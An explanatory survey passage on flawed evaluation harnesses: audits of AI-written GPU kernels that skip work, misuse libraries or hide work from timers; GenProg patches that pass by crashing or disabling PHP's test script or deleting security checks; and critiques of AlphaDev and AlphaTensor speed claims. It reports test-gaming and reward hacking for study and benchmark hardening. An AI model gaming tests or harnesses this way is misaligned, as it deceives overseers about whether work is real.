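In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for six harnesses, including those of KernelBench and robust-kbench. They rebuilt two of the six from published descriptions, so those two may differ from the originals. They also audited 716 kernels, checking whether each kernel's output was correct, whether it did the main work itself, and whether the timer covered all of that work. Of these, 172 passed, 397 failed and 147 were left undecided.

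Each harness rejected 9 to 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, a false rejection rate of 5.2% to 12.2%. Of the kernels that a harness accepted and that had a conclusive audit result, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit.

More of these failures came from kernels that left the main work to an existing library (313) than from kernels with incorrect output (118), though some did both. To detect reliance on a library, the audit replaces the result of a library call with random noise and checks whether the kernel's output changes, which would show that the kernel depends on that call. It then checks the call against the task's rules, because the same call can be forbidden in one task and allowed in another. For example, a kernel that is supposed to implement addition is not allowed to call a library's addition routine, but a matrix multiplication kernel might be allowed to use that routine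 for a minor last step.

For the largest collections, however, Li, Song and colleagues added the ban on library calls themselves. The original prompts for CUDA-L1 and Sakana's system did not ban libraries outright. Failures under this rule help show whether a model can write kernels, but a library call is not a problem for someone who only wants a fast, correct program.

The count of wrong outputs is more useful for judging Sakana's results. The audit found them in 35 of 229 kernels from Sakana's archive, or 15%, compared with one in 213 in Shah and Shrestha's sample. Sakana's search could explain part of the difference, because selecting for speed favours kernels that skip work. Sakana's system could translate 229 tasks, so the 229 kernels are probably the ones selected for each task. The two teams also used different tolerances and tasks, which could matter just as much.

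### Who checks the checker

Li, Song and colleagues had two people examine 120 of the kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts, and a third settle their disagreements. After weighting the sample to represent the whole collection, they estimate that the audit rejected 96% of the kernels that people judged faulty, but passed only 63% of those judged sound.

By that standard, the audit's false rejection rate is about 37%, several times the rates it assigned to the six harnesses. Some of these rejections come from disagreement about rules. For example, one kernel, for part of the Llama language model, spent 99.6% of its GPU time in NVIDIA's libraries. The reviewers accepted it because its description openly said that the matrix multiplications were unchanged, but the audit applied a stricter rule and failed it. According to the audit, between 56% and 71% of the accepted kernels in the CUDA-L1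 and Sakana collections are faulty. Estimates based on the human reviews are lower, between 44% and 52%.

The human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. The two reviewers disagreed on 29 of the 120 kernels, almost a quarter.

When Li, Song and colleagues gave the audit a test kernel that deliberately hid work in a second queue, the audit missed that too. Its finding of no timing violations among the 716 CUDA-L1 kernels is therefore no evidence that they are free of this fault.

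A checker can also avoid choosing faulty kernels by choosing none for many tasks. In a further experiment, Li, Song and colleagues used each harness to choose one of five kernels for each of 232 tasks. The six existing harnesses chose a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, and people judged 15% to 41% of the chosen kernels faulty. The audit chose a kernel for 62 tasks (27%). People judged one of those kernels faulty and gave no verdict on another.

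### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these results into one rate of false acceptance. The table shows what each percentage counts.

| Study | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | About 4,060 submissions, before acceptance | Exploits that the harness detected | 14.5% |
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 accepted kernels | Faults that no tolerance excuses | 39.5% |
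| Shah and Shrestha, without the NaN test | The same kernels | The same, for the remaining tests | 8.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 command-line tasks | At least one exploit by models told to cheat | 16% |
| Li, Song and colleagues | Accepted kernels that the audit could decide | Wrong output or forbidden library use | 51.7–66.9% |

An average of the five numbers would not describe any real group of kernels, because they count different things in samples from different models. The first row counts exploits that a harness stopped, the second and last count faults that a harness let through, and the fourth counts tasks rather than programs. The two rows for Shah and Shrestha also describe the same kernels, so pooling the rows would count those kernels twice.

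The teams also disagree about what counts as a fault. Suppose a model speeds up a 32-bit matrix multiplication just by switching on TF32. Lin and colleagues would reject the kernel if its error exceeded their tolerance. Zhang and colleagues would accept it but measure no speedup, because their baseline also uses TF32. Zhong and colleagues chose their 12x threshold partly so that such kernels would not count as attacks.

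Shah and Shrestha also ran their 2,638 accepted kernels through a copy of KernelBench's ordinary test, with its original tolerance of 0.01, and 166 of them (6.3%) failed. This result avoids most of the disputes above because it doesn't depend on a stricter definition of correctness. Differences in hardware, software and random inputs may explain some of the failures, but the failing kernels were already in a training set as examples of successful code.

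## Automated bug repair judged by weak tests

A search can find the gaps in a harness without understanding the code it changes. GenProg, a bug-repair system older than today's language models, copies and deletes a program's statements at random and keeps the versions that pass the most tests. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs.

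### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg needs a program's source code and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It stores each candidate patch as a list of edits. Each edit deletes a statement, replaces it, or inserts another before it. GenProg copies inserted and replacement code only from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program often already contains the code needed to fix it.

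1. GenProg creates 40 random patches.
2. It applies each patch and runs the program on the failing tests and a random 10% of the others. The score is the number of tests passed, with the originally failing tests counted twice.
3. It picks high-scoring patches as parents and combines them in pairs, by joining their lists of edits and dropping each edit with a probability of one half.
4. It adds a random edit to every patch and returns to step 2.
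5. It stops when a patch passes the whole test suite, or after ten generations or 12 hours.

When choosing which statements to edit, GenProg weights those run only by failing tests ten times as heavily as those that passing tests also run. This is sensible because the bug is more likely to be there, but it also steers the search towards code that no passing test covers. A third of the random edits are deletions, and deleting a statement that the passing tests never run can't make any of them fail.

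Beyond that, the score does little to guide the search. For most of the 105 bugs, the unpatched program fails only one test. Qi and colleagues point out that a patch can't show partial progress on a single test, so the genetic search easily becomes a random one.

### The 2012 claim

Le Goues and colleagues took bugs from eight open-source C programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. To avoid picking easy cases, they systematically searched the programs' histories for versions that passed tests an earlier version had failed. Of the bugs, 44 came from the programming language PHP and 24 from libtiff, a library for image files.

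The researchers ran ten searches per bug on rented cloud computers. The experiment cost $403, or $7.32 for each of the 55 reported repairs. A successful search took 96 minutes on average. For comparison, they cite an online backup company that paid outside programmers an average of $17 per non-trivial fix.

The paper warns that developers must inspect and validate the patches. Le Goues and colleagues say they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches themselves, and they leave a study of patch quality to future work. They discuss two patches in detail and find both about as good as the human fixes. According to Qi and colleagues, GenProg found one of those two only with the help of human annotations.

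### Patches that failed the tests they had passed

Qi and colleagues reran the test suites on all 414 patches that GenProg's developers had released, and compared the program's output with the correct output. Only 110 patches passed. The other 304 produced wrong output on at least one test in the suite they had supposedly passed. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch passed.

The harness failed mainly on two programs. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, normally 0 if nothing went wrong. A patched program that produced a wrong image, or none, could therefore pass as long as it exited normally. This flaw let through 137 of the 155 libtiff patches.

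PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it with the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore change the behaviour of the script testing it. If the patch made PHP quit early with exit code 0, the script quit too, and the harness recorded a pass. The harness also discarded the part of the result that indicates a crash, so it recorded a pass when the script crashed. Of the 167 PHP patches, 138 passed in these ways. According to the slides for the talk *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (2015), the harness would accept a version of PHP that does nothing except exit.

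Running the script with an unpatched copy of PHP would have closed most of this gap. The same separation between candidate and harness would have kept later AI agents away from their scoring code.

Two other repair systems, RSRepair and AE, reused GenProg's testing code and so had the same faults. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit as GenProg but searches at random, while AE tries single edits systematically. When Qi and colleagues checked the output, only 5 of RSRepair's 75 libtiff patches and half of AE's 54 reported patches passed.

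### Passing by deleting the feature

Even among the 110 patches that really passed, only five were correct, and those five covered just two bugs. For the rest, Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that exposed the remaining fault. They also found that 104 of the 110 only removed functionality, by deleting code or by making a function or the whole program stop early.

A bug in libtiff illustrates this. Each entry in an image file has a number of values (the count), and each value has a size in bytes (the width). The library multiplies the two to get the total size. If the product is too large for a 32-bit number, it wraps around to a small one, and the library uses a size that is far too low. To detect this, the code should divide the total by the width and check that the result equals the count. The buggy version divided the count by the width and compared the result with the total.

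| | Valid entry | Malicious entry |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 6 | 1,073,741,825 |
| Width | 4 | 4 |
| Total, as stored in 32 bits | 24 | 4 |
| Buggy check (count ÷ width = total?) | 1 ≠ 24, rejected | 268,435,456 ≠ 4, rejected |
| Developers' fix (total ÷ width = count?) | 6 = 6, accepted | 1 ≠ 1,073,741,825, rejected |
| GenProg's patch (no check) | Accepted | Accepted |

The test suite contained valid images that the buggy check rejected, but no image that triggered the overflow, so a patch that deleted the check passed every test. The patch also reopened a known security hole that, Qi and colleagues note, could let a remote attacker run their own code. Including one malicious image in the test suite would have caused the patch to fail.

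GenProg's patches for gzip, a compression program, failed in a less obvious way. They were meant to fix an infinite loop on a malformed archive. The gzip test suite fills newly allocated memory with a nonzero value to expose code that wrongly assumes the memory starts as zeros. All but one of the patches stopped the loop only under this setting. In normal use the memory contained zeros, and the loop came back. Like the kernels in Sakana's archive that passed because of leftover answers, these patches depended on what the test environment had put in memory. The remaining patch stopped the loop, but gzip could then no longer decompress any nonempty file.

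GenProg's two correct patches also delete code, and they are correct because the human developers had deleted the same code. One removes an obsolete check from PHP. The other removes Python's handling of two-digit years, which worked properly but which the developers had decided to drop. Qi and colleagues count 36 such deliberate changes among the 105 "bugs".

### Kali, a tool that can only remove things

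If nearly all the passing patches remove functionality, a tool that only removes functionality should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. It applies these changes one at a time to the 500 most suspicious statements, which gives fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each bug in their results. It uses no genetic search and never inserts code from elsewhere in the program.

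| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a patch that passes the tests | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The last two columns use the corrected checks. For RSRepair, these columns cover only the first five patches per bug. Even the corrected libtiff scripts didn't check the whole image, and the researchers had to reject seven of Kali's patches by hand.

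Kali works as a control experiment. It passes the tests for 27 bugs although it can't repair anything that needs new code, so the fact that GenProg passes them for 18 is no evidence that its more elaborate search achieved anything. This comparison also doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of which patches are correct. Few of the kernel benchmarks had a comparable control, but one would be easy to build. It would submit kernels that return zeros, return their input unchanged or leave their output memory untouched, and count how many tasks they pass.

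Kali's patches often point to the line or function that the developers later changed, so a programmer could use them to locate a bug. Qi and colleagues recommend Kali for that purpose and not as a way to produce fixes.

### Better tests did not produce better patches

GenProg stops at the first patch that passes the tests, so a wrong patch might keep it from reaching a correct one. Qi and colleagues tested this possibility by repairing the harness, adding their new tests, and repeating every GenProg run that had ended in a wrong patch. They got 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of these two bugs, GenProg found no patches.

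GenProg apparently could not have produced most of the correct patches. SPR, a later system that can make a wider range of edits, could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were among the edits GenProg could make. Fixing the harness therefore eliminated GenProg's false successes but did not lead it to any new correct patches.

Dividing the $403 by two bugs instead of 55 raises the estimated cost to about $200 per correct fix, well above the $17 that the backup company paid. That estimate doesn't include the time a developer would need to find the two correct fixes among the 55.

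### Plausible patches and correct patches

Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible if it produces the right output on every test in the suite, and correct if it eliminates the bug. Of the 55 bugs GenProg reportedly fixed, 2 had a correct patch, 16 had only plausible but incorrect patches, and 37 had no plausible patch.

GenProg's developers counted a bug as repaired once the program passed its tests. They took this definition from earlier work by Martin Rinard and others, and Rinard later co-wrote the re-examination. The definition is a fair defence for counting the 16 as repaired, provided readers understand "repaired" in this narrow sense. It doesn't justify counting the 37, since those patches failed the tests as well.

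The GenProg team cooperated, as far as Qi and colleagues describe it. Claire Le Goues told them that the libtiff scripts came from libtiff's own developers, and Westley Weimer commented on a draft. The team was also working on the harness, and a later version no longer counted crashes as passes. The number of PHP bugs with an accepted patch fell from 28 to 20. But that version still ran PHP's test script with the patched PHP and checked only the exit code for libtiff. The project's web page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, still gives the result as 55 of 105 bugs repaired for $8 each.

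Before the re-examination, Weimer and two co-authors had asked programmers questions about patched code and found that the programmers could maintain a sample of GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones, with less effort. Qi and colleagues object that this study failed to expose obviously wrong patches, and that code is naturally easier to maintain once the difficult part is gone. Another warning sign had come from a different team, which got patches from GenProg for only 16 of 119 bugs (13%), compared with 52% in the 2012 paper. That team worked with Java instead of C, which may explain some of the difference.

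The gap between plausible and correct patches also appears outside GenProg's benchmark. Qi and colleagues cite a study that ran versions of GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 Java bugs. Its researchers examined 42 plausible patches by hand and judged only eight to be undoubtedly correct. Better systems narrow the gap but don't close it. Prophet learns from past human patches which changes are likely to be right. According to the slides by Qi and colleagues, it found plausible patches for 42 of the 105 bugs in GenProg's benchmark and correct ones for 15.

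### From random edits to language models

GenProg's patches for PHP disabled the script that was testing them. GenProg had no access to the harness's code, no representation of what PHP is for, and no way to form a plan. It made random edits, and the harness kept those that happened to break the script in a way that passed the tests. As with Sakana's memory bug, the exploit alone is weak evidence of intent, though most people would suspect sabotage if an AI agent did the same.

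Language models now attempt the same task, and tests still decide whether their patches are accepted. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a problem report from a real Python project and accepts its patch if a fixed set of tests passes. Its scores therefore count what the 2015 paper calls plausible patches. The earlier ratio of 2 bugs with correct patches to 18 with plausible ones shouldn't carry over, because a language model can read the report and write new code, and many of its patches will be real fixes. But it can also recognize what a test checks and write a patch that satisfies just that check, which GenProg could do only by luck.

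Tests taken from a project's history can also be too strict. If they require a function name or error message wording that the bug report never mentions, they reject patches that solve the problem in another way. GenProg's harness erred by accepting bad patches, so its count of 55 was clearly too high. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can produce a score that is too high or too low, and finding out which requires someone to read both the accepted and the rejected patches, because rerunning the same tests won't reveal it.

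## AlphaDev's sorting routines and how much faster they are

GenProg's patches could pass their tests and still be wrong because nobody can test a large program on every input. A program that sorts three numbers needs only 13 tests to cover every case. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on such exhaustive tests in AlphaDev, a system that searches for short sorting routines. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) reported that AlphaDev's routines cut sorting time by up to 70% for five numbers and by about 1.7% for more than 250,000. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, added the routines to its C++ standard library.

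Google DeepMind (2023) presented AlphaDev's algorithms as "surpassing those honed by scientists and engineers over decades". A press summary from Nature Asia added that human experts could not optimize such algorithms any further. Critics accept that the code sorts correctly, but dispute whether it is the shortest possible, whether DeepMind compared it with good enough code, and how much it helps in practice.

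### How AlphaDev builds a routine

Sorting libraries usually split a long list into smaller and smaller parts, and call a special short routine once a part has only a few numbers. One long sort can therefore call these routines thousands of times.

AlphaDev writes sorting routines in assembly, using a processor's basic instructions, such as copying a number or comparing two. Mankowitz and colleagues turned the task into a single-player game in which each move adds one instruction. The harness runs the program on a set of test inputs and compares the results with the correct order. The reward depends on correctness and on either the program's length or its measured running time. A neural network learns from earlier games which instructions are worth trying.

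The human baselines for sorting exactly three, four or five numbers are sorting networks, which compare and swap numbers in a fixed sequence. They contain no branches, points where a comparison determines which instruction runs next. Processors predict the outcome of a branch to avoid waiting for it, and they lose time when the prediction is wrong. AlphaDev shortened the routine for three numbers from 18 instructions to 17 and the one for five numbers from 46 to 42. For four numbers, it matched the human baseline of 28 instructions.

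### Testing every order

A routine that only compares and copies numbers handles 3, 1, 2 the same way as 300, 100, 200, because only their order matters. Three numbers can come in 13 orders: six with all numbers different, six with two equal, and one with all three equal. Four numbers have 75 orders and five have 541. A routine that correctly sorts one example of each order for a given length will sort any input of that length. Testing every order therefore gives a far stronger guarantee than testing five random inputs, as KernelBench does.

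Checking a routine for seven numbers on every possible order takes 47,293 tests, so Mankowitz and colleagues looked for a shortcut. By a classic theorem, a sorting network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts any other sequence, which would reduce the tests for four numbers from 75 to 16. But the theorem doesn't hold for assembly programs in general. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. It is two instructions shorter than the best correct routine, so a search that rewarded short programs and used only those 16 tests would have ranked it higher. The researchers avoided the problem by restricting conditional copies (instructions that copy a number only if the last comparison came out a certain way) to cases where the theorem holds.

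Leaving out ties can also let a wrong program through. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, test routines for three numbers only on the six orders without ties. They argue that this is enough, but it doesn't seem to be. A program might compare two numbers and copy one if the first is smaller and the other if the first is larger, but copy neither if they are equal, leaving an old value in place. Some of the routines they count as correct could have this fault.

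AlphaDev's tests were exhaustive for sorting but not for every routine it optimized. DeepMind also used AlphaDev to optimize a routine that decodes compressed whole numbers, and reported that the result ran about three times as fast as the human version. DeepMind tested that routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses.

### The saved instruction

Sorting three numbers takes three compare-and-swap steps of four instructions each, plus three instructions to load the numbers and three to store them. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, translated DeepMind's routine into runnable code and marked the instruction that AlphaDev removed. In pseudocode, where each "if" uses the result of the comparison above it, the routine is:

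```
load a, b, c

t = b
compare c with b
if c < b:   t = c
if c < b:   c = b        (now t ≤ c)

m = a
compare c with a
if c < a:   m = c
if c < a:   c = a        (now c is the largest)

a = m                    <- AlphaDev removes this line
compare m with t
if m ≥ t:   a = t
if m < t:   m = t

store a, m, c
```

The line that copies m into a is unnecessary. Before the third step, m is the smaller of a and the earlier c. If m is at least t, the next lines overwrite a with t, so the copy has no lasting effect. If m is less than t, it must have come from a, because c was at least t. In that case a already holds the right value.

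Mankowitz and colleagues call this the "AlphaDev swap move". It is a real simplification, and it works only because the first step has already put two of the numbers in order.

### What the 70% compares

On an Intel Skylake processor, the time to sort five 32-bit integers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, a 3.4x speedup. These times appear to be per number, since no processor could sort the 262,144 numbers of the longest test in the listed 61 nanoseconds. Removing a few instructions out of 46 could not have saved that much, but DeepMind's routines also avoid the branches that LLVM's old ones used. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the branchless code and the swap move, but do not measure them separately.

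AlphaDev's routine for sorting four numbers is the same length as the human sorting network, so it gains nothing from a saved instruction. Yet the new LLVM code for four numbers took 57% to 75% less time than the old code, depending on the processor and the type of number. This suggests that LLVM could have had most of the gain by switching to an ordinary sorting network.

Mankowitz and colleagues also tested routines that accept a varying number of items, this time against a baseline that called sorting networks. AlphaDev's versions took 3.9% less time for up to three items, 5.3% less for up to four and 5.8% less for up to five. These figures are better evidence of AlphaDev's own contribution than the 70%.

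Ullrich and Hack tested routines that sort three numbers, alone and inside quicksort, a common method for sorting long lists. They also enumerated all 5,602 of the shortest routines that passed their tests.

| Routine for three numbers | Alone | Inside quicksort |
|---|---|---|
| Simple C++ that swaps numbers in memory | 27.7 ms | 829 ms |
| Simple C++ that swaps local variables | 6.6 ms | 778 ms |
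| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 787 ms |
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 5.8 ms | 759 ms |
| Slowest of the 5,602 | 10.9 ms | 982 ms |

The first two rows use the same method. In the second, the compiler produced conditional copies instead of branches, and the routine ran slightly faster than AlphaDev's, even without removing the instruction that AlphaDev removed. This is an objection to the baseline, because a programmer could have obtained the same gain by rewriting a few lines of C++.

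### From 70% to 1.7%

The saving on a whole sort is

reduction in total time = share of time spent in the short routines × reduction in those routines

The 1.7% matches DeepMind's result for 32-bit whole numbers on an ARMv8 processor. In that test the short routines took 51% to 61% less time, so they must have accounted for about 3% of the original sort's running time, which is the most that speeding them up could save.

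| Numbers sorted (ARMv8) | Old time per number | New time per number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.52 ns | 2.15 ns | −61.0% |
| 16 | 9.59 ns | 9.15 ns | −4.6% |
| 1,024 | 28.5 ns | 27.7 ns | −2.6% |
| 262,144 | 51.8 ns | 50.9 ns | −1.7% |

The gain drops sharply between lists of 5 and 16 numbers because LLVM's library handles much of a 16-number list with other code. It then shrinks slowly because each doubling of the list adds roughly one more round of splitting, which AlphaDev didn't change, while the saving per number stays below one nanosecond.

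Ullrich and Hack measured the same effect. Replacing the slow C++ routine with AlphaDev's cuts running time by 76% when the routine runs alone but by only 5% inside quicksort.

The 1.7% is also one of DeepMind's better results for long lists. Across three processors and three types of number, sorting 262,144 items ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, with an average gain of about 1%. The slowdown was for decimal numbers on Skylake, where sorting was also slightly slower at several shorter lengths.

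DeepMind argues that even a small gain has practical value because programs call these routines so often, which Mankowitz and colleagues estimate at trillions of times a day. On the ARMv8 processor, each call that sorts five numbers saves about 17 nanoseconds. A trillion such calls would save about 4.7 hours of processor time, spread over all the computers that use the library. That is worthwhile for a change that requires nothing from users, but it is a small amount for the whole world.

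### Whether 17 instructions is the minimum

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. They had to enumerate about 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with methods for skipping some of them. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two counterexamples. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other, which has 15 instructions and no branches, turns the results of three comparisons into an index and looks up each number's final position in a small table.

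Ullrich and Hack nevertheless confirmed DeepMind's result for programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional copies, which they presume is the kind DeepMind searched. Neri's 15-instruction routine uses more complex instructions, and his loop reads one memory location repeatedly, which AlphaDev's rules forbid. The brute-force search's result is probably correct for the programs it covered, but Mankowitz and colleagues stated it too broadly.

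Neri also disputes the speed claim. He wrote a straightforward C++ routine that ran between 1.06x and 1.29x as fast as AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and processor. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. Neri thinks somebody has very likely written it before. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, Neri's best entry was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone (7.1 milliseconds against 6.7) but faster inside quicksort (776 against 787). With differences this small, the ranking depends on the compiler and the surrounding program.

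The length of a routine is therefore a poor guide to which of two good routines is faster. Mankowitz and colleagues justified using length to measure speed by showing that it was almost perfectly correlated with running time for branchless routines. But their sample included routines several instructions longer than necessary, and extra instructions take time to run. The 5,602 routines in Ullrich and Hack's enumeration all have the same length, yet the slowest takes almost twice as long as the fastest. AlphaDev's ranked 1,494th when run alone. For routines with branches, the correlation disappeared or reversed, so DeepMind rewarded measured time instead.

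### Whether the search needed reinforcement learning

Another objection concerns the novelty of the method. Ullrich and Hack ran a conventional search with sorting-specific rules on an ordinary computer. It found a routine for sorting three numbers in about 0.1 seconds and one for five in 11 minutes. They put AlphaDev's times at six minutes and about 17.5 hours, on Google's specialized AI chips. Their fastest settings may discard some of the shortest routines, but a slower, exhaustive search showed that no routine for four numbers uses fewer instructions than the standard network, so AlphaDev could not have shortened it.

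Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind had already found something similar using a search that makes random changes to a program and keeps most of the improvements. Starting from a standard sorting network, the search found routines as short as AlphaDev's for sorting three, four and five numbers, with less computation. They argue that starting from a nearly optimal program is a substantial advantage, since AlphaDev starts from nothing. The random search failed to find the best routines when it also started from nothing, and AlphaDev beat it on routines with branches.

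That is a fair defence of AlphaDev as a general search method, but a less convincing reason to use it for these routines, because programmers already had good sorting networks to start from.

### Faster code that DeepMind did not compare

Justine, who writes a C library, tested whether the short routines improved her own sorting function. It sorted 255 megabytes per second with them, about 7% less than the 275 it sorted without them, and removing them also made the code smaller. Her result casts doubt on the routines' practical benefit, but it comes from one processor and one type of number. Her function also uses a simple method called insertion sort for lists of up to 32 numbers, so when the special routines are removed, insertion sort handles the shortest lists too.

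She also measured vqsort, a sorting library from Google, at 1,155 megabytes per second, more than four times as fast as her function with the AlphaDev routines. Vqsort uses vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Mankowitz and colleagues note that popular libraries such as LLVM's did not support this kind of sorting at the time. That is a good reason to compare the new code with LLVM's old code when proposing a change to LLVM, but it doesn't justify treating the old code as the best that people had written.

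A standard sorting network can be faster than AlphaDev's routines if it uses different instructions. Many processors can pick the smaller or larger of two numbers in a single step, without a separate comparison. Ullrich and Hack wrote standard networks with these instructions and measured 5.3 milliseconds for three numbers, compared with 6.7 for AlphaDev's routine. For five numbers, the times were 12.2 and 16.2 milliseconds.

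## Matrix multiplication and mathematical search with AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

A little algebra can prove that a matrix multiplication scheme works for every pair of matrices. The proof is needed because tests can't cover every pair, whereas AlphaDev's tests could cover every possible order of three numbers. Google DeepMind searched for such schemes with AlphaTensor in 2022 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. The disputes about their results concern whether the schemes were new and how much time they save. AlphaEvolve has also worked on mathematical problems that have no exact check, and it sometimes found loopholes in those.

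### Strassen's seven multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write it out as follows, where a and b are the entries of the two matrices and c those of their product:

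```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)             p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22             p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11             p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6          c12 = p2 + p1
c21 = p6 + p3                    c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions, so it is a poor way to multiply matrices of single numbers. But the entries can also be blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two blocks with m rows takes about 2m³ operations, while adding them takes m². With 1,000 rows, one block multiplication takes about as many operations as 2,000 block additions, and Strassen's method avoids one multiplication with only 14 extra additions.

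The same method can compute each of the seven block products. Applied twice, it multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. More generally, suppose a scheme multiplies n-by-n matrices with r multiplications. With k rounds of splitting, it multiplies N-by-N matrices, where N = n^k, using r^k = N^(log_n r) multiplications. The exponent is 3 for the ordinary method and log₂ 7, or about 2.807, for Strassen's. A 4-by-4 scheme with 48 multiplications lowers it to about 2.792.

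Theorists have methods with much lower exponents, about 2.373 in 2022, but those do not yield practical algorithms, so DeepMind searched for explicit schemes for small matrices.

### Proving a scheme correct

Every scheme of this kind has the same form. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of those products. To check an entry, one multiplies out the brackets. For Strassen's c12:

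p1 + p2 = a11b12 − a11b22 + a11b22 + a12b22 = a11b12 + a12b22

This is the correct formula, and the calculation never used the values of the entries, so it holds for all matrices.

For 4-by-4 matrices, the check compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. A computer can do this in whole numbers or fractions, without rounding. The check has no tolerance or timer to exploit, and anyone can repeat it without access to the system that found the scheme.

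In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) built this check into AlphaTensor's search. The search is a single-player game, as with AlphaDev, but it starts with the table of required coefficients. Each move chooses one product and subtracts its contribution from the table, and the player wins when every coefficient is zero. The moves then add up to a correct scheme with one multiplication per move. The player loses one point for each move, which favours short schemes.

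### AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications

AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. If multiplying out a scheme leaves an unwanted 2a11b22, the term vanishes modulo 2 but makes the answer wrong with ordinary numbers.

Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert their 47-multiplication schemes to ordinary arithmetic by changing some plus signs to minus signs. A solver proved that no choice of signs works for those schemes, although other schemes that work might exist. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications for this size. It did better on some other sizes, such as a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix, where it needed 76 multiplications instead of 80.

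The 47 is a genuine mathematical result, but it is no help to neural networks, which need ordinary arithmetic.

AlphaTensor also lowered the record for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within the same month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) reduced it to 95 in a note titled *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story*, which refers to AlphaTensor's 13 authors by their initials. They started from AlphaTensor's scheme and transformed it until they could remove one multiplication.

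Kauers and Moosbauer's other result is more of a challenge to AlphaTensor. They used the same technique to get from the ordinary method, which takes 64 multiplications, to a different 4-by-4 scheme with 47, though they had the advantage of knowing that 47 was possible.

### What AlphaTensor's timings compare

Fawzi and colleagues also trained AlphaTensor to find schemes that run fast on two particular chips, an NVIDIA V100 and Google's TPU v2. They split large matrices into 16 blocks each, used the new scheme once to combine the blocks, and left the block products to existing software. On the TPU, they measured these speed gains over standard multiplication:

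| Rows in each matrix | Strassen's method applied twice | Faster of two AlphaTensor schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 15.8% |

Strassen's 1969 method already provides half to two thirds of each gain. The scheme that AlphaTensor optimized for 8,192 rows uses the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method but more additions. It is faster because the compiler can merge its additions more efficiently. The timings are therefore evidence that AlphaTensor can tune code to a chip, but they don't measure the value of the 47-multiplication scheme.

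The researchers' first timing method put one scheme's advantage over Strassen's at anywhere from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the GPU kept changing its clock speed. They then timed the baseline immediately after each candidate and used the ratio of the two times. They also made each multiplication depend on the one before it, so that the GPU could not run several at once, which would have made them look faster.

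However, they did not count the time to split the matrices into blocks and reassemble the result. They argue that custom GPU code could make this time negligible, which is plausible, but they did not write that code. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called the AlphaTensor results "more theoretical than practical at this point".

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well on an evaluation program the user supplies. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it developed a search program that found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. A bug in the search program would not invalidate the scheme, since anyone can expand it and compare its 4,096 coefficients with those of the true matrix product.

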